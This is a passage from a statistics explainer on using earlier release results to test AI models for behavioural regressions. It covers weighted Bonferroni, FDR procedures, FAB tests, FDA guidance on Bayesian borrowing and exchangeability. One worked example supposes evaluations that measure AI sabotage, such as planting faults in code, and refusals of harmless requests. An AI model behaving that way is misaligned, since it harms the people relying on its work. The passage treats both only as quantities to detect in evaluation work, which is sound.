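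In simulations with 20 or 100 patients per group, Calderazzo and colleagues used a nominal level of 2.5%, a cap of 7.5% and a floor of 1%. They compared their rules with a robust mixture and an adaptive power prior, all adjusted to the same maximum error rate. Their rules lost the least power relative to the uniformly most powerful (UMP) test. However, a plain one-sided test at the level of the cap always has at least as much power as any capped rule. The advantage of borrowing is that the capped rule's false-alarm rate can be well below its cap when the history is accurate.

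Mariani, Golchi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing*, accept the extra false alarms but show what the earlier results contribute. They compare the posterior odds that an effect exists with two thresholds. One reproduces the UMP test. The other would match the UMP test if the prior contained no information, and it stays the same when the analyst adds earlier results.

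Suppose the developer's prior for a change has a mean of six points and a standard deviation of three, as in the earlier credible-interval example. The second threshold is odds of 19 to 1, which any observed rise above one point meets. It gives 95% power against a six-point rise, but a false-alarm rate of 37%. Reproducing the UMP test requires odds of about 200 to 1. An observed rise of four points gives odds of about 108 to 1, which meets the second threshold but falls short of the 200 to 1 needed to match the UMP test. Seeing both comparisons shows readers that the verdict depends on the prior.

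### Averaging the error rate

Some Bayesian statisticians would apply the 5% target to the error rate averaged over a prior, rather than to the error rate at every possible true value. Calderazzo and colleagues found that when the control group's true mean follows the prior, full borrowing keeps the average type I error rate at its nominal 2.5% and has more power than the ordinary test. In the pooled example, the conditional rates of 1.3%, 3.6% and 8.4% also come from a distribution that averages to the target, 5%.

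A developer can also control the false alarm rate averaged over the likely true changes. The null hypothesis "the new model is no worse" includes models that improved, and these rarely cause false alarms. Suppose true changes have a mean of one point and a standard deviation of two, as estimated from the 40 invented evaluations. Among behaviours that did not get worse, the ordinary one-sided test raises a false alarm only 2.4% of the time on average. The developer could flag every rise above 3.9 points and still keep this average at 5%, which would increase the power to detect a true six-point rise from 64% to 76%.

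For a behaviour that did not change at all, though, the false-alarm rate would be 9.7%. The UMP argument predicts this increase in return for the added power. The average rate is lower because it includes behaviours that improved, but it too will be above 5% if the developer's prior overstates how often behaviours improve. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues don't reject borrowing. They argue that it leads to fewer wrong decisions if the earlier information is reliable, so the important question is whether to trust that information.

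### What drug regulators accept

Drug regulators have faced this choice for longer than AI developers. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledged in a 2018 draft that conventional control of type I error "generally limits or completely eliminates the benefits of borrowing". The FDA had also accepted historical controls for certain epilepsy trials, a design in which the type I error rate can in principle reach 100%.

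The agency's current position is in a January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The guidance was still a draft in September, according to the programme for an American Statistical Association conference session, *FDA's CDER and CBER PDUFA VII Guidance on Use of Bayesian Methodology* (2026). Conventional trials usually limit the one-sided family-wise error rate to 2.5%, but the draft says this criterion may not be appropriate for a Bayesian trial that borrows information.

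It describes three ways to set the standard for success. A company can calibrate its Bayesian rule to the type I error rate, which suits trials with uninformative priors or complicated adaptive designs. It can interpret the posterior probability directly if the prior accurately summarises the external evidence. Or it can weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

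When a company and the FDA agree not to calibrate to type I error, the relevant measures depend on a prior, and include power averaged over that prior and the probability that a positive conclusion is correct. The company has to specify and justify its prior in advance. It should also calculate these measures under other plausible priors, including pessimistic ones, and simulate what happens if the new data conflict with the earlier data, including when the drug has no effect in the new patients.

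The FDA has already accepted this kind of evidence. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent recurrent *C. difficile* infection, after a phase 3 trial whose main analysis formally incorporated data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

Borrowing still needs a strong justification. The FDA wants companies to consider whether a trial without borrowing is feasible and to show that the earlier data are relevant. The International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug regulators' standards, asks for much the same in a 2025 draft guideline, as Sauer and colleagues note. It is not yet clear when the FDA expects calibration to type I error and when it considers calibration optional. RAPS, a publisher of regulatory news, reports that the industry group BIO has asked the agency to specify this.

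## Dividing the error budget among many evaluations

Earlier results can't add power to a single one-sided test with a fixed false-alarm rate, but they can help a developer divide one limit on false alarms among 40 evaluations. The Bonferroni correction gives every test an equal share, though the guarantee also holds for unequal shares. If earlier results suggest that some behaviours are more likely than others to have got worse, the developer can loosen the thresholds for those tests and tighten the rest. This is consistent with the UMP argument because each favoured test gains power through a higher type I error rate of its own, while the limit for the whole set stays the same.

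### Weighted thresholds

The weighted Bonferroni procedure gives each of *m* tests a weight *w*ⱼ of zero or more, with the weights averaging one. It rejects a null hypothesis when the p-value is at most *w*ⱼα/*m*, where α is the family-wise limit. *Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Wasserman and Roeder, 2006) gives a short proof that the limit holds. Each true null hypothesis has at most a *w*ⱼα/*m* chance of rejection, so the chance of any false rejection is at most the sum of these bounds, which can't exceed α because the weights average one. The proof works whether or not the tests are independent.

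The weights must not depend on the new data. A developer who waited for the results and then gave the smallest p-value a weight of 40 would be testing it at 5%, and would raise a false alarm 87% of the time when nothing had changed. Weights based on earlier releases avoid this, provided the predecessor's score doesn't enter both the weights and the new comparison. Rerunning the predecessor for the new comparison prevents that overlap, as it does for a FAB test.

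Suppose the developer uses earlier results to pick out ten of the 40 invented evaluations, perhaps because those behaviours have often got worse in past releases. The developer gives these ten a weight of 3.4 and the other thirty a weight of 0.2, so that the average weight is one. With a family-wise limit of 5%, the p-value thresholds are 0.00425 for the ten and 0.00025 for the thirty, instead of 0.00125 for all 40. In a one-sided test, a rise is then significant if it exceeds 7.9 points in the ten or 10.4 points in the thirty, compared with 9.1 points under equal weights.

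The table shows the power to detect a nine-point rise, which is three standard errors. The last column gives the share of all such rises that must fall among the ten flagged evaluations for the weights to increase the expected number of detections.

| Weights (ten / thirty) | Power in the ten | Power in the thirty | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 49% | 49% | |
| 2.5 / 0.5 | 60% | 41% | 41% |
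| 3.4 / 0.2 | 64% | 32% | 53% |
| 4 / 0 | 66% | 0% | 74% |

By chance alone, 25% of the rises would fall among the ten. With weights of 3.4 and 0.2, the ten picked using the history must contain about twice that share before the weighting helps.

Weights work with the false discovery rate too. Christopher Genovese, Kathryn Roeder and Larry Wasserman showed in 2006 that an analyst can divide each p-value by its weight and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the results. The FDR guarantee is the same as for the unweighted procedure. Here are the five smallest p-values from the earlier Benjamini-Hochberg example, on the assumption that history had flagged four of them and that the other 35 p-values are all above 0.2:

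| p-value | Weight | p-value divided by weight | Limit | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.00125 | Yes |
| 0.0030 | 3.4 | 0.0009 | 0.00250 | Yes |
| 0.0110 | 3.4 | 0.0032 | 0.00375 | Yes |
| 0.0190 | 3.4 | 0.0056 | 0.00500 | No |
| 0.0036 | 0.2 | 0.0180 | 0.00625 | No |

The unweighted procedure also rejected three null hypotheses, but not the same three. The weighted procedure rejected one with a p-value of 0.011 but did not reject one with a p-value of 0.0036. A developer who publishes such results should include the weights, because rejections that don't follow the order of the p-values will otherwise look like a mistake.

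Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, describe a study of nicotine dependence that used weights like these. It tested 3,713 genetic variants and gave those in 52 receptor genes ten times the weight of the others. With a generous FDR of 40%, it identified 39 variants, of which 78% were in the favoured group, although that group made up only 15% of the variants tested. Some of that concentration would have appeared even if the favoured genes were no more relevant than the rest, because their thresholds were ten times as high. Roeder and Wasserman's own simulation is better evidence of a gain, because they knew which effects were real. Among 100,000 tests with 20 weak real effects, the ordinary Bonferroni correction found two and the weighted version found five, with no false discoveries.

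### Behaviours with no history

*Weighted mining of massive collections of p-values by convex optimization* (2016) points out that testing only the most promising candidates is an extreme form of weighting, in which every other test gets a weight of zero. This is dangerous for a safety team. A behaviour that no earlier model showed has no record of getting worse, so a simple rule based on past regressions would give its test little or no weight. The developer would then be least likely to notice new kinds of problem.

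A minimum weight, or floor, prevents this with little loss of power. In the table of weights, raising the floor from 0 to 0.2 lowers power in the ten flagged evaluations from 66% to 64% and raises it in the other thirty from 0% to 32%. This trade is favourable because the rejection threshold, measured in points, changes slowly as the weight grows. A developer can also choose the floor based on the power it needs, for example setting it at about 0.46 to keep at least a 40% chance of detecting a nine-point rise in any evaluation. Roeder and Wasserman prove that, under a constraint of this kind, two levels of weight are enough to maximise the number of tests that reach a chosen high power.

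Roeder, Devlin and Wasserman, in *Improving power in genome-wide association studies*, set a floor by mixing 5% of the average weight into every group's weight. They simulated 10,000 tests in ten groups and estimated each group's weight from its own results. Power rose by 14 percentage points when the five promising groups contained nearly all the real effects and few tests without one. A partly accurate prior can reduce power more than an uninformative one. Power fell by five points when half of the real effects were scattered among the unpromising groups, but by only two when 90% were, because the estimated weights were then almost equal.

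### Optimal weights from earlier studies

If the developer knew every true effect, it could calculate the weights that maximise the expected number of detections. These weights are highest for medium-sized effects, because a more generous threshold makes little difference to very small effects, which would still be missed, or to very large ones, which would be detected anyway. But the developer doesn't know the effects, and the weights can be very sensitive to small errors in the assumed effects. In one of Roeder and Wasserman's examples, 10% of 1,000 hypotheses have a large effect and a weight of 10. Changing another 10% from no effect to an effect of 0.03 standard errors cuts the weight on the large effects to about 0.01.

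Dobriban, Fortney and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Multiple Testing Under a Gaussian Prior on the Effect Sizes*, instead give each effect a normal prior based on an earlier study. With effects measured in standard errors of the new study, the prior for effect *i* has mean ηᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. For a one-sided test that rejects above a cut-off *c*ᵢ, the probability of rejection averaged over the prior is

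1 − Φ((*c*ᵢ − ηᵢ)/√(1 + σᵢ²)).

Their algorithm chooses the cut-offs that maximise the sum of these probabilities while keeping the total error budget fixed. The cut-offs then determine the weights. If the prior is wrong, the developer loses statistical power, but the family-wise limit still holds.

Suppose earlier releases suggest that changes average six points in the ten flagged evaluations and zero in the other thirty, with a standard deviation of three points in both groups. The optimal weights are then about 3.7 and 0.11. If the prior is right, the developer can expect to flag 3.5 rises with these weights, compared with 2.8 under equal weights. The expected number of rises flagged is also 3.5 with the hand-picked weights of 3.4 and 0.2, and 3.4 with weights of 2.5 and 0.5, so a developer has little reason to optimise the weights precisely or to omit a floor on them.

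The prior's standard deviation matters for new evaluations. If one of the thirty had no history, the developer could reflect this uncertainty by giving it a standard deviation of six points instead of three. Its optimal weight would then be about 0.85 rather than 0.11, even though its prior mean is still zero. A new evaluation gets too little weight when the developer treats a lack of data as evidence of no change. A minimum weight is still useful in case the priors are too narrow.

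Dobriban and colleagues tried their method on three pairs of genetic studies, using the first study in each pair to set the weights for the second. The table shows how many separate regions of the genome each version found with a family-wise limit of 5%:

| Earlier study and new study | Equal weights | Earlier effects treated as exact | Uncertain prior | Prior variance ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
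| Coronary disease, coronary disease | 4 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Blood lipids, schizophrenia | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Kidney function, coronary disease | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Using an earlier study of the same disease doubled the number of discoveries, while using the lipid study left only one of four discoveries. A much wider prior avoided that loss but also removed the gain in the first pair of studies. Dobriban and colleagues call the results "somewhat inconclusive" and have no principled way to choose how much to widen the prior. For a developer, the first pair resembles using results from the same evaluation on earlier models, and the other two pairs resemble using results for a different behaviour that seems related.

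Counting related results separately can exaggerate the number of discoveries. In the lipid example, before the researchers merged neighbouring variants, the weights appeared to raise the number of discoveries from 116 to 223, but all 223 lay in one region. Similarly, ten flagged rewordings of one safety test would amount to a single finding.

### Learning the weights from the new results

Nikolaos Ignatiadis and colleagues introduced independent hypothesis weighting (IHW) in *Data-driven hypothesis weighting increases detection power in genome-scale multiple testing* (2016). IHW learns weights from the same data that it tests. It needs a covariate, a known feature of each test. The covariate should help predict which effects are real or easy to detect, but it must be independent of the p-value when the null hypothesis is true. For an AI evaluation, the covariate could be the number of prompts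 or whether the latest training targeted the behaviour.

The method splits the tests into groups called folds. It sets the weights in each fold using the relationship between p-values and the covariate in all the other folds, then rescales those weights to average one within the fold. A test's own p-value therefore never influences its weight. Ignatiadis and Huber (2017), in *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing*, prove that this keeps the family-wise error rate within its limit if the folds are independent, even when the tests within a fold are dependent.

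The proof for Benjamini-Hochberg also requires all the true null hypotheses to be independent of one another and of the real effects. While it learns the weights, the method has to hide the exact values of p-values below a threshold, and it can reject only hypotheses whose p-values are below that threshold. Ignatiadis and Huber give a counterexample in which the procedure fails to control the FDR without these changes, although the standard software controlled it in their simulations without them.

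Their largest application tested about 16 billion pairs of genetic variants and genomic regions on two chromosomes. The covariate was the distance between the variant and the region, since nearby variants are more likely to have an effect. They set the weights for each chromosome using data from the other. At an FDR of 1%, IHW more than doubled the number of discoveries compared with an unweighted procedure that had the same guarantee.

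Forty evaluations are far too few for this. With two folds, the method would have to estimate each set of weights from 20 p-values, most of them probably from behaviours that hardly changed. But a developer with ten past releases has 400 old comparisons from which to learn how covariates relate to regressions. Weights based on those comparisons are fixed before the new data arrive, so the developer can use ordinary weighted Bonferroni without folds.

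### The two-groups model and the local false discovery rate

The two-groups model explains why different tests should have different thresholds. It assumes that a share π₀ of the null hypotheses are true and that their test statistics have density *f*₀. The rest have density *f*₁. The local false discovery rate (local FDR) is the probability that a null hypothesis is true given its exact test statistic *z*. By Bayes' rule, it is

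π₀*f*₀(*z*) / (π₀*f*₀(*z*) + (1 − π₀)*f*₁(*z*)).

In the running example, suppose ten behaviours truly rose by six points and thirty did not change. A behaviour with an observed rise of exactly six points then has a 29% chance of being unchanged, which is its local FDR. If the developer flags every observed rise of six points or more, about 12% of the flags are false on average. This is the ordinary FDR, and it is lower because it averages over the whole list of flags, including some very large rises.

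Now suppose that six of the ten real rises are among the evaluations flagged by history and the other four are among the remaining thirty. The same observed rise of six points has an 8% chance of being false in the flagged group and a 47% chance in the other. It makes little sense to apply one threshold to both. Under the model, the most efficient rule rejects wherever the local FDR is below a common limit. With a limit of 20%, the cut-offs are:

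| Rule | Cut-off in the ten (points) | Cut-off in the thirty (points) | Real rises found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore history | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Use history | 4.5 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Using history therefore detects 30% more of the real rises with practically the same number of false alarms. These figures assume that the developer knows the two densities and the share of real changes in each group. *The functional false discovery rate with applications to genomics* uses empirical Bayes to estimate these quantities from the data and calculates the thresholds directly. IHW uses similar estimates only to choose weights, so poor estimates reduce its power but don't affect its guarantee. With 40 evaluations the estimates would be poor, which is a reason to use weights.

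### Storey's optimal discovery procedure

The statistician John Storey's optimal discovery procedure is the single rule that, applied identically to every test, finds the most real effects for a given expected number of false discoveries. It extends the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which gives the best rule for one test, to many tests. For a result *z*, the procedure adds up the probability densities of *z* under all the real effects and divides by the sum of its densities under all the true null hypotheses. It rejects the null hypothesis when this ratio exceeds a cut-off shared by all the tests.

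As Wasserman and Roeder note, the rule switches between one-sided and two-sided testing automatically. If all ten real changes are rises, the ratio increases with *z*, so the test is one-sided. If five are rises and five are falls of the same size, the test treats the two directions equally. With eight six-point rises and two six-point falls, the ratio depends only on the distance of *z* from −0.35. This is exactly a FAB test with *b* = 0.69, which is slightly more sensitive to rises than to falls.

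In practice the analyst doesn't know which effects are real, so the procedure must estimate the densities from all the results together. Hoff describes the procedure as similar in spirit to his own method, but with a more flexible linking model that treats the tests as interchangeable. But a FAB test sets *b* without using its own result, which preserves that test's error rate. Storey's criterion concerns the total number of false discoveries, so some true null hypotheses can have a much higher chance of rejection than others.

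### Which guarantee suits a release decision

As with partially Bayes p-values, a guarantee that holds on average is enough for choosing which evaluations to rerun. But a decision to release or delay a model often depends on one or two behaviours, and controlling the FDR doesn't limit the chance of error for those particular behaviours.

The result for one behaviour can also depend on which other behaviours are tested. Suppose the developer adds 20 measures of writing style to the 40 safety evaluations, and all 20 have obviously changed. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure counts them as discoveries, which raises the limit for the smallest safety p-value from 0.00125 to 0.0175. If none of the safety behaviours changed, the chance of at least one false safety alarm is about 50%. The FDR is still below 5%, because false safety discoveries are usually few compared with the 20 correct discoveries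 about style.

If a behaviour could block a release, the developer should fix the type I error rate of its test in advance. A weighted Bonferroni procedure allows this, because its weights can reflect importance as well as probability. If the developer reserves 2% of the 5% budget for one critical evaluation and divides the rest equally, the critical test has 83% power against a nine-point rise, while power in each of the other 39 falls from 49% to 43%. The family-wise error rate across all 40 tests is still at most 5%.

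A release decision also depends on missed regressions, which neither the FDR nor the family-wise error rate limits. With a budget this tight, the critical test would still miss more than half of all six-point rises. The developer could give that test a separate 5% limit, which would raise its power against such a rise to 64%. The chance of a false alarm somewhere in the release could then approach 10%.

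### False discovery rates with FAB p-values

A developer testing for a change in either direction can also use FAB tests in a weighted procedure. Whether the FDR guarantee still holds depends on where *b* comes from.

If the developer sets every *b* from earlier releases, each FAB p-value depends on the new data only through its own test statistic. When the test statistics are independent, so are the p-values, and the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds exactly. If the developer instead sets each *b* from the other 39 evaluations in the same release, each p-value is still valid by itself, but the p-values depend on one another because each result influences the tests of the others. Bonferroni and its weighted version remain valid, but the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee may not hold.

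Hoff examined this dependence in a simulation of 1,000 positions along a line, such as sites on a chromosome. The true effect at each position was −1, 0 or 1 standard errors, and equal effects came in long runs. To test each position, the FAB method used its neighbours to predict the likely direction of the effect. The linking model was deliberately wrong, since it assumed that effects vary smoothly. Hoff generated 100 datasets and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with an FDR target of 0.20:

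| | Ordinary p-values | FAB p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Observed FDR | 0.106 | 0.108 |
| Real effects found | 2.0% | 7.7% |

Both false discovery rates (FDRs) were well below the target, mostly because the procedure allows for the possibility that every null hypothesis is true. Only about 574 of the 1,000 were true, so the expected FDR for the ordinary tests was about 0.115. The dependence between FAB p-values caused no visible problems. The FAB tests found nearly four times as many real effects as the ordinary tests, but still missed more than 90% of them, because an effect of one standard error is very hard to detect.

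In Bryan and Hoff's simulations with no real effects, the FDR of the FAB tests matched its target of 0.1, even though *b* depended partly on the other results in each dataset.

Hoff also tried a shortcut that fits the linking model once to all the data, including the result under test. The results were almost identical, because one observation in 1,000 barely affects the fit. With 40 evaluations, each result makes up 25 times as much of the data, so a developer should leave each result out when estimating its own prior. This takes little time for so few tests.

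The fourfold gain is probably more than a developer could expect. In Hoff's simulation, runs of real effects lasted about 40 positions on average, so a position's neighbours nearly always had the same effect. Separate safety behaviours have no natural order and may not change together. Measuring one behaviour at many conversation lengths would be closer to the simulation, because a rise at 20 turns makes a rise at 25 more likely.

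## Exchangeability and the guarantees that depend on it

Every method of borrowing relies on some link between the earlier results and the new one. Most models of this link assume exchangeability, the judgement that relabelling the studies would not change what one expects of their effects. If that judgement is wrong, some methods only lose power, while others produce biased estimates or extra false positives.

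### The definition and de Finetti's theorem

Let *p*(*a*, *b*, *c*) be the probability density for true changes of *a* points in a first evaluation, *b* in a second and *c* in a third. The three changes are exchangeable if

*p*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *p*(*a*, *c*, *b*) = *p*(*b*, *a*, *c*) = *p*(*b*, *c*, *a*) = *p*(*c*, *a*, *b*) = *p*(*c*, *b*, *a*)

for all values of *a*, *b* and *c*. With more evaluations, the same must hold for every possible reordering.

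The FDA's 2010 *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* gives a practical definition of exchangeability. Suppose two earlier trials of a device had adverse event rates of 5% and 7%. A new trial is exchangeable with them if nobody has information that its rate will fall below, between or above those two. By symmetry, each of the three possibilities then has a probability of one third. Similarly, a developer who considers the next change in a behaviour exchangeable with five past ones should put the chance that it will be the largest rise so far at one in six. If the developer thinks the chance is much higher, it knows something that the linking model leaves out.

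The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeability implies a common prior. For yes-or-no outcomes, Poirier (2010) describes the theorem in terms of coins: exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence of outcomes are a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. Someone with such beliefs has to reason as if one coin of unknown bias produced every outcome, with a prior for the bias. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, applies the general version to the effects in related studies. If the effects are exchangeable, they have a population distribution *p*(θ | φ), where φ stands for its unknown features, and

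*p*(θ₁, …, θₙ) = ∫ *p*(θ₁ | φ) × … × *p*(θₙ | φ) *p*(φ) dφ.

Given φ, each effect is an independent draw from the same population, which is the common prior. In the normal-normal model, φ consists of the mean μ and the variance τ², and empirical Bayes methods estimate both from the studies.

The theorem shows only that a common prior exists. As Bernardo stresses, it generally doesn't give the population's shape, so the normal distribution is a further assumption. The theorem also requires infinite exchangeability, which Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* defines as exchangeability within every finite subset of an endless sequence. If a developer knew that exactly ten of its 40 behaviours had got worse, the 40 would still be exchangeable, but no common prior could describe them. Learning that one behaviour had got worse would lower the chance for any other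 from 25% to 9 in 39, or 23%, and under a common prior that chance could never fall. To use the theorem, the developer has to regard the 40 evaluations as part of an unlimited supply of similar ones.

### Neither identical nor independent

Exchangeable effects can differ greatly, since the definition limits only what the developer can predict about which effect will be larger. In 1972, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked whether an exchangeable prior for schools was realistic, given records showing that schools differ widely. In *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), Andrew Gelman replies that Kempthorne was wrong to take "exchangeable" to mean "identical". Identical effects are the special case in which τ is zero.

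Exchangeable effects are usually not independent. Suppose a release is equally likely to be good or bad. Each behaviour has a 20% chance of getting worse in a good release and a 60% chance in a bad one, so before any results arrive, the chance for every behaviour is 40%. Once the developer learns that one behaviour got worse, a bad release becomes more likely, and the chance for each of the others rises to 50%. If the effects were independent with a known distribution, the other 39 evaluations would contain no information about the fortieth. A FAB test needs a different kind of independence, between the chance error in the new result and the data used to set the prior.

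The FDA applies exchangeability to both patients and studies. Patients are exchangeable within a study but rarely across studies, while the studies' true rates may be exchangeable. In AI evaluation, prompts correspond to patients and evaluations to studies. Pooling an old run with a new one assumes that their prompts are exchangeable, which is a much stronger assumption than that the two evaluations' effects are exchangeable.

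### Refusals, sabotage and known differences

Suppose 30 of the developer's 40 evaluations measure refusals of harmless requests and ten measure sabotage, such as planting faults in code. The latest training was meant to reduce these refusals. It lowered refusal rates by an average of five percentage points and left the average sabotage rate unchanged. Within each group, the true changes have a standard deviation of two points. Anyone who knows the purpose of the training can predict which group's rates fell more, so the 40 changes are not exchangeable.

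An analyst who treats them as exchangeable anyway gets a common prior with a mean of −3.75 points and a standard deviation of about 2.9. If a sabotage behaviour did not change, its shrunken estimate still averages about −1.9 points, which falsely suggests an improvement. A FAB test with the same prior has *b* = −2.6 and flags a rise in sabotage only if the observed rise exceeds 12.7 points. Its type I error rate is still 5%, but it detects a true six-point rise about 1% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary two-sided test. With a separate prior for each group, *b* would be zero for sabotage and the FAB test would be the same as the ordinary test.

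In a similar medical example from Bernardo, one would hesitate to treat all patients' responses to a drug as exchangeable if the patients differed in dose, sex and ethnic group, but doing so is often reasonable within each combination of the three. This assumption, called exchangeability conditional on covariates, allows the effects to differ in ways that the covariates predict and requires only the remaining differences to be exchangeable. To apply it, the analyst adds the covariates to the linking model as predictors, as Bryan and Hoff did with their historical features.

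Conditional exchangeability is the usual answer to the objection that no two evaluations are ever exchangeable. Any two evaluations do differ in some way, but exchangeability describes what the analyst knows about them. University of Helsinki course notes quote a textbook by Gelman and colleagues: "In practice, ignorance implies exchangeability." An analyst who received the 40 results without their names would have no basis for treating any of them differently. One reader of Gelman's post had treated all the randomised trials in a large medical database as exchangeable, and called this a choice about which information to use. If he were told that a trial was in phase 2, he would compare it with the other phase 2 trials.

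That reply doesn't justify ignoring what the developer knows, and it doesn't protect against differences that nobody suspects. In the discussion below the post, Gelman points out that leaving out an available predictor amounts to assuming that its coefficient is exactly zero, which is false in almost any real problem. Another reader objects that an analyst who starts from exchangeability can learn from the data that the order mattered only by abandoning the model. The same reader accepts that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without one we could learn nothing about later observations from earlier ones.

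Adjusting for covariates also requires detailed records. Suppose a model makes false reports on 6% of short tasks and 14% of long ones. If the old evaluation had equal numbers of each and the new one has 80% long tasks, the same model's overall rate rises from 10% to 12.4%. A developer that has the old results for each prompt can reweight them to match the new mix. A developer that has only the old total would have to assume that task length affected the old model as much as it affects the new one. The FDA warns that this kind of assumption can't be tested.

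Predictions for new combinations of covariates are even less reliable. Ganong, Garg and Kasy (2026), in *Literature Review and Evidence Aggregation*, used earlier studies to predict how job training would affect long-term employment among people who had been out of work for a long time, a combination that no earlier study had measured. Assuming that the effects of population and time horizon add up, they predicted a gain of 9.4 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that borrowed little from dissimilar studies gave 5.8 points with a standard deviation of 6.7. Without data on the combination, the choice between the two depends on which economic theory the analyst believes. A developer faces the same choice when it predicts how a behaviour will change in a setting where it has measured only other behaviours.

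### Model generations in order

Medical device trials are a close parallel to model releases. Lee (2024), in *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, notes that results can vary substantially because devices change between generations and doctors differ in their training, technique and patients. Lee's main example is a device that must show an adverse event rate below 12%, after a pilot study recorded five events in 100 patients. A trial of 150 patients has a false-alarm rate of about 2% without borrowing, and 27% if the pilot patients are counted in full. Lee argues that such an increase is scientifically sound only if the two studies are exchangeable.

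Successive models may not be exchangeable, because they come in order. Suppose the rate of some behaviour over five generations was 20%, 17%, 14%, 11% and 8%. An exchangeable prior ignores the order of these rates, so it would predict 14% for the next model, while continuing the trend would give 5%. Ignoring the order causes only a modest error in a shrunken estimate here. The trend spreads the rates out, so τ is about 4.7 points, and shrinkage moves a measured 5% from 200 prompts only to 5.9%.

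A developer can often restore exchangeability by modelling the changes instead of the rates. In this example every change is −3 points, so their order contains no information. But the rate can't fall below zero, so the trend can last for at most two more releases. The changes may also depend on what each round of training targeted, in which case the model would have to include the training target as a covariate.

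Even if the changes are exchangeable, five of them say little about how much changes vary. If the developer knew five past changes exactly and they followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for τ would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times its estimate. With an estimate of two points, τ could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7. For a new result with a standard error of three points and a prior mean of one, that range has large consequences:

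| τ (points) | Weight on the new result | Shrunken estimate for a measured six-point rise | *b* in a FAB test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.14 | 1.7 points | 4.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 2.5 points | 1.5 |
| 5.7 | 0.79 | 4.9 points | 0.2 |

The FAB test could therefore be almost one-sided or almost the ordinary two-sided test, but its type I error rate is 5% either way. In practice the past changes are noisy too. If each had a standard error of three points and the true τ were two, the simple recipe would give an estimate of zero for τ about 40% of the time. Combining the histories of many behaviours gives a more stable estimate, but only if those behaviours vary by similar amounts.

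### Archives that contain mostly alarming results

Developers are more likely to write up results that worried someone. Suppose past changes had a true mean of one point and a standard deviation of two, each measured with a standard error of three. If the developer kept only the significant rises, those above 4.9 points, about 14% of the results would remain, and they would average 6.8 points. They would also be so similar that the recipe would set τ to zero. Anyone who took this archive at face value would conclude that every behaviour rises by 6.8 points at every release, and the shrunken estimate would be 6.8 whatever the new evaluation found.

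Partial selection does less damage but is harder to notice. If the developer was ten times as likely to keep a significant rise as any other result, the archive's average would be 4.2 points and the estimated τ about 2.5. With the prior from this archive, the rule that declares a rise when the 95% credible interval lies above zero has a false-alarm rate of about 14%, compared with 0.3% under the correct prior.

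Economists have measured selection like this in published research. Ganong and colleagues reanalysed four collections of studies, using a method that compares precise studies with noisy ones. If journals publish mainly significant results, a noisy study needs a larger estimate to appear in print, and the pattern of estimates and standard errors shows how strong the selection was. They estimate that insignificant results were only 5% to 28% as likely to be published as significant positive ones. The average effect after correction was 12% to 21% of the simple average:

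| Effect studied | Simple average | Model without correction | Same model with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job programmes on the employment rate | 0.083 | 0.057 | 0.010 |
| Unemployment benefits on time out of work (elasticity) | 0.513 | 0.382 | 0.107 |
| A $1 cash transfer on monthly consumption | 0.127 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| Nudges on the targeted outcome | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Selection explains only part of the reduction. The uncorrected model already gives less weight to noisy studies or outliers, which accounts for most of the reduction in the cash transfer studies and all of it in the nudge studies. The correction makes a large difference only in the first two rows. For those, a cruder method that averages only the most precise studies gives 48% and 68% of the simple average, although Ganong and colleagues argue that their data contradict one of that method's assumptions. Their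 own method assumes that effect sizes are unrelated to standard errors, an assumption that would fail if researchers ran small studies where they expected large effects. The corrected averages are also imprecise, and three of the four are less than 1.3 standard errors from zero.

A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by logging every evaluation it runs. Ganong and colleagues left 241 of the nudge estimates uncorrected because these estimates came from two government units, not academic journals. The FDA recommends including both favourable and unfavourable earlier studies and examining the reasons for including or excluding each one.

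### What fails in each method

The methods differ in how the earlier results enter the analysis, and this determines the harm when those results are not exchangeable with the new one:

| Method | What the developer takes from earlier results | What happens if they are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| FAB test | The direction in which to concentrate power | Power falls; the type I error rate stays at 5% |
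| Weighted Bonferroni | Each test's share of the error budget | Power falls; the family-wise limit holds |
| Shrunken estimate | A value to shrink towards, and how far | The estimate is biased |
| Moderated t-test | The typical amount of noise | False alarms rise to 11% in the five-run example if the variance doubles |
| Test against an archived score | The old model's rate | False alarms rise to 38% if the new setting adds four points |

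The guarantees in the first two rows still require a correct sampling model, and *b* or the weights must be independent of the chance errors in the new comparison. Exchangeable effects do not remove the need for either condition. If the analyst ignores clustering among the prompts, a FAB test gives too many false alarms even with a perfect prior. A developer should also report power in both directions, because the error rate alone would not reveal a bad prior like the one in the sabotage example.

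The bias of a shrunken estimate is (1 − *w*) times the gap between the prior mean and the true effect. Stein and James proved that shrinkage lowers average error, and their result doesn't require exchangeability. Robbins wrote in 1951 that the observations could concern a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star. But if a developer applies a prior from past releases to one new evaluation, the gain depends on that evaluation resembling the past ones.

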